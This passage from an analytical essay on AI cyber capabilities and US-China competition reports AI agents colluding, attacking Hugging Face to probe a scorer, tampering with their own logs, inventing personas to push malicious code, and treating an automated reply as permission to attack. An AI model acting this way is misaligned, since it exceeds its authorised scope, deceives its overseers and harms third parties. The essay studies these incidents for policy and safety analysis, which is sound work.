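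Mythos Preview is a real example of the flaw-finder in the top row of Jervis's table, as useful for attack as for repair. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who could pass its checks.

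Some of Anthropic's reasons were the same as those of a government that builds a defensive AI out of fear. The company expected other developers to reach the same abilities soon, including some who would not use them safely. It mentioned attacks backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Anthropic's conduct was more reassuring than its language. It reported flaws to the people who maintain the software, and their repairs protect Chinese users as well as American ones. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the flaw's details) and promised to reveal the details after the repair. Outsiders can then check that Anthropic knew about the flaw when it said it did. They can't use the hashes to check that the list is complete, so a suspicious intelligence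 service could still wonder whether someone had kept a few flaws for later use.

### Astra and Daybreak

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI similarly offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests, days after delaying a more capable model called Astra. Defenders got access through a programme named Daybreak, whose partners include Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued that attackers would soon use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, leaving defenders "a narrowing window to prepare".

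OpenAI had delayed Astra because the model reached the "critical" level for hacking on the company's own risk scale during safety testing. It had broken out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, safeguards had to cover both malicious use of the model and unauthorised action by the model itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version could review code for security problems but would not create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Trusted Daybreak users were to get more of its abilities later.

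### How long was the head start?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* overview page promises defenders a "head start" but doesn't say how long it will be. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, offer a rough guide to its length. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

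Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes both models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. The comparison is indirect, because AISI's April test of Claude used a small, weakly defended network. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* adds that OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra to the public two weeks before the results came out, with safeguards that the tested version lacked. So within eight months of Anthropic's announcement, a competitor was selling a model that, without its safeguards, was probably better at hacking than the one Anthropic had kept from the public.

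The head start ends when someone hostile builds a comparable system, steals one, or gets past a model's safeguards, not when a company begins selling a safeguarded model. Nobody outside the hostile groups is likely to know that date, so companies and governments have to plan without it.

AISI's result also shows more about attack than defence. The simulated network had automated protection but no security team to respond, its software lacked recent patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

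Even a head start might not give defenders the advantage. Suppose the Glasswing partners repaired 95% of the 10,000 flaws they had found by June. An attacker with a similar model could still look for the remaining 500, and might need only one or two to enter a particular network. The repairs would make attacks harder and more expensive. They would help most where owners install them quickly, so a hospital that updates its computers once a year would benefit much less than Apple.

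### What governments gained

Governments got early knowledge of these models and sometimes used versions unavailable to the public. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post that relies on press reports, lists the US government among Astra's first testers. AISI tested Astra before its release and with the filters against hacking turned off. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how officials elsewhere in the British government gave teams frontier models and let them build their own tools to check the government's published code.

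This access did not amount to control. According to the same blog post, the Pentagon still called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in September because the company had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Two days earlier, the commerce secretary had said that the administration trusted the company. Anthropic could refuse in public. The staff of a secret government project would find that much harder, which is one reason Forethought gives for worrying about a single national project.

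### Where the parallel with a secret project ends

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their restricted models, named their partners and described what the models could do. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Because of these announcements, rival governments could learn that the systems existed without relying on spies, and software companies in other countries could prepare.

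For several weeks, however, Mythos Preview was something like a secret defensive AI. Anthropic and some of its partners were already using it before the announcement, while most of the world did not know that anyone could find flaws on that scale. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the secret got out when a blog post about the model leaked because of human error and a badly configured publishing system. This fits the view of Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI companies leak, though a government laboratory would probably not have leaked in this way, because it would have had no reason to draft a blog post.

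Neither company describes using its model against a rival, which is mild evidence against the idea that anyone with a powerful new capability will feel forced to use it. But the pressure on them was weaker than in the scenario. They feared that hackers in general would gain these abilities, whereas a government that feared subjugation by one particular rival would have more reason to attack it. The absence of reports also shows little about intelligence agencies, because a government that used such a model to break into foreign networks would try to hide it.

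Chinese leaders could have seen the programme as less purely defensive than Anthropic did. All 11 launch partners were American, and Anthropic's announcement described repairing the world's software but also called for lasting American superiority. In September China agreed to talks with the United States about AI in general, which is poor evidence of how Chinese leaders judged Glasswing or Daybreak.

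### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

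About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Around 700 of them joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it used only internally and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They started looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also read their records to check that they had reached those answers in the approved way. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to learn about a check that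 OpenAI had never set up, somewhat as Compton urged a faster bomb programme to beat German physicists who weren't building a bomb.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 that had already been active on the shared message board for at least four hours, over 90% took part. Having many AIs watch another may therefore fail to control it, because agents built from the same few models may make the same bad judgement together. Such correlated errors also affect the unilateralist's curse.

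The incident partly supports the idea of instrumental goals. The agents sought information and wider access to computers because these would help them get a passing score. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% made small changes. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

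However, the agents did not behave as if their own survival mattered most to them. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and several of these ended or broke their own runs while producing information for the others. Many of them had little to lose, because their time was nearly up or they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Even so, a group of agents that will sacrifice its members for a common project could be harder to stop than one in which each agent protects only itself.

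METR's researchers had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

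### AISI's tests on the open internet

Later that month, AISI had an incident of its own. It was running a security exercise with access to the open internet when its staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's limits, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Because both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, the other nine runs must all have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5:

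| | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it considers several cases close calls because the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

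In the table, Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but this roughly sevenfold difference is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts for others working on the same problem. Later agents found and used them, so one unusual agent could have raised the total.

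AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence in trying to complete the task. Mistakes in some instructions made agents believe that no permitted solution existed, as with the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't thought this was necessary. It can't be sure when the agents understood that the people and organisations were real.

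AISI contained the incident within about an hour of finding it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had general security monitoring but no system for watching the agents as they worked. A secret project might watch its agents more closely, but if it missed something, members of the public who noticed would not know whom to tell.

### Astra and the missing permission

AISI next built a simulation to see whether other models would behave similarly, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of its test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated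 internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably no human had written the reply. A rule that only a human may authorise an attack would fail if the AI could decide what counts as authorisation. The builders could reduce this danger with a separate system that blocks an attack until an identified person approves it, as long as the AI couldn't break into that system too.

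By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes from the company's own tests that Astra generally breaks security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Both findings could be true if Astra breaks fewer rules on average but more in the kind of task that AISI chose because of earlier incidents. Astra may also have noticed that AISI's test environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. A model that notices this could behave worse than it would in reality because nothing seems to be at stake, or better because it suspects a test.

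### Were any of the agents trying to protect something?

None of these reports describes an agent that attacked to defend itself, its owner or a country. METR found agents trying to learn how the test was scored and to help each other, and AISI found agents trying to finish a security exercise. The incidents show that AI systems take unauthorised action, but not the move from defence to attack that Turchin and Denkenberger expect. The first-strike calculation, in which a long period of protection makes an attack worthwhile, remains untested.

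This is only partly comforting, because an AI can apparently exceed its limits for much more ordinary reasons than fear. Suppose a government tells its defensive AI to reduce the number of successful attacks on the power grid, and the AI concludes that it can't do this by permitted means. It might break into a foreign network for information, or tamper with the records its operators use to count attacks.

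AISI and OpenAI both stress that these models ran with reduced safeguards, under conditions the public never encounters. That is important reassurance for ordinary users, but a secret defensive AI would resemble the tests more than the public product. Its owners would probably remove the filters against hacking so that it could study attacks, and a task like "prevent every intrusion" could easily be impossible.

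In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. Australia is an American ally, but if the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether a company had lost control of its software or the US government had ordered an operation.

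### From the Manhattan proposal to the Super Intelligence Force

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission can only advise Congress, so its recommendation is good evidence that the idea had reached official Washington, but not that the government adopted it.

In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force. Despite its name, it is a small coordinating group, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials responsible for competition and consumer protection, defence research and the federal workforce. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It must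 also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents.

Trump's announcement gave the Force the job of coordinating federal work and talking to companies, consumers and religious groups, but not of building an AI. The choice of an intelligence chief shows that the White House treats AI as a security matter, and the Force's report could still recommend a larger government role.

Its name is also misleading. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever the law allows. The order covers official letters, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). When American officials say they must win the race for SI, they may mean only that American companies should sell the best AI products, but a foreign analyst who took the words literally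 would conclude that the United States had announced a race to superintelligence.

The officials' other remarks would not change that analyst's mind. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and notes that the secretary of war had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. All this is evidence that the government wants to stay ahead and fears coming second, but not that it has a secret superintelligence project.

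The US government also asked companies to restrain their AI systems. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that companies agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from hacking "in unintended ways". This wording addresses unauthorised action, but an attack that an official deliberately ordered would be intended, so the accord would do nothing to prevent unilateral use.

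### A channel for incidents

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, and afterwards both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to SI and the Chinese one to AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

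The leaders claimed to have settled little. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

An incident channel could help with a case like the Australian one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental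 attack that shuts down a hospital.

The channel is much less suited to a hidden project. A government that warned its rival about an accident in such a project would reveal that the project existed, and perhaps some of what it could do, so it would be tempted to stay silent until the rival noticed the damage. By then its explanation would be less believable, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. The channel would work better if both sides used it early and for small incidents, so that each could check the other's reports against what it had seen itself.

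### An unwritten understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the meeting, as VOA points out, so the public has only Bessent's account.

That account leaves the scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent referring to "any military decisions" in one sentence and a "major military operation" in another. A missile strike would count under either wording, but the first alone might cover secretly disabling a data centre, which is the kind of attack a government would be most likely to make against a rival's AI project.

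An officer could also satisfy the understanding by approving whatever the AI recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports clear limits, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's advice. He added that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and more time for human thought slows those decisions. The American military has similar reasons to value speed.

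The promise is about whether a human takes part in the decision, so both governments could keep it and still build superintelligence and order it to attack. It could reduce the risk of unauthorised action in war, but it does not restrict unilateral use. A law would be more durable than a spoken promise between two leaders. A senator had introduced bills in June to preserve human responsibility in American military AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November.

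### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People who say that China is "racing" can mean that it is trying to sell better AI than American companies do, to use AI in its armed forces, to develop AGI first, or to build a superintelligence that would let it overrule everyone else. The evidence that China is competing in products and military uses is strong. The evidence that it is trying to build such a superintelligence is much weaker, and arguments for an American crash programme depend on that claim.

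American officials mostly offer evidence of competition. Bessent said Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks. If true, this shows that some attackers use those models, but not what the Chinese government intends. Bessent also had an interest in making the claim, since he used it to argue that American laboratories must stay at the frontier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That gives Chinese leaders a reason to race, but it doesn't show that they are aiming for superintelligence.

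Chip purchases are a more concrete test. The United States allowed licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could legally get. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away, and that coming second meant being subjugated, should want every good chip it could buy. The low number of orders fits better with a long effort to become independent of American suppliers.

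The test isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that the Trump administration restricted such remote access in the same week. The restriction suggests that American officials thought the rented chips mattered. A government might also refuse American chips for a secret project because it feared hidden tracking or sabotage.

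For illustration, suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that China has a crash programme for superintelligence. She thinks orders would be this low 30% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it didn't. Her estimate should fall to

(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 11%

So the low orders should make her less worried, but not certain that there is no secret programme. Xi's statement about human control deserves less weight, because a leader with a secret programme would say the same thing. China's agreement to a dialogue is also weak evidence, since China accepted no limits or inspections. Rendall and his co-authors found no clear sign of a secret programme either.

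A Chinese analyst who applied the same test to the United States would have better public evidence of a race than an American analyst has about China. She could quote the US president on the importance of winning, point to American companies whose models can break into hardened networks, and note that Washington was tightening chip controls while it talked. Such public statements may be more common in Washington because American politics is more open, so they don't prove that American leaders are more determined.

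The competition can get faster even if neither government wants superintelligence. Bessent called continued progress by American laboratories the best defence against Chinese models. If Chinese officials reason the same way about American models, each side will keep building more capable systems to protect itself from the other's, and each new system will also be usable for attack.
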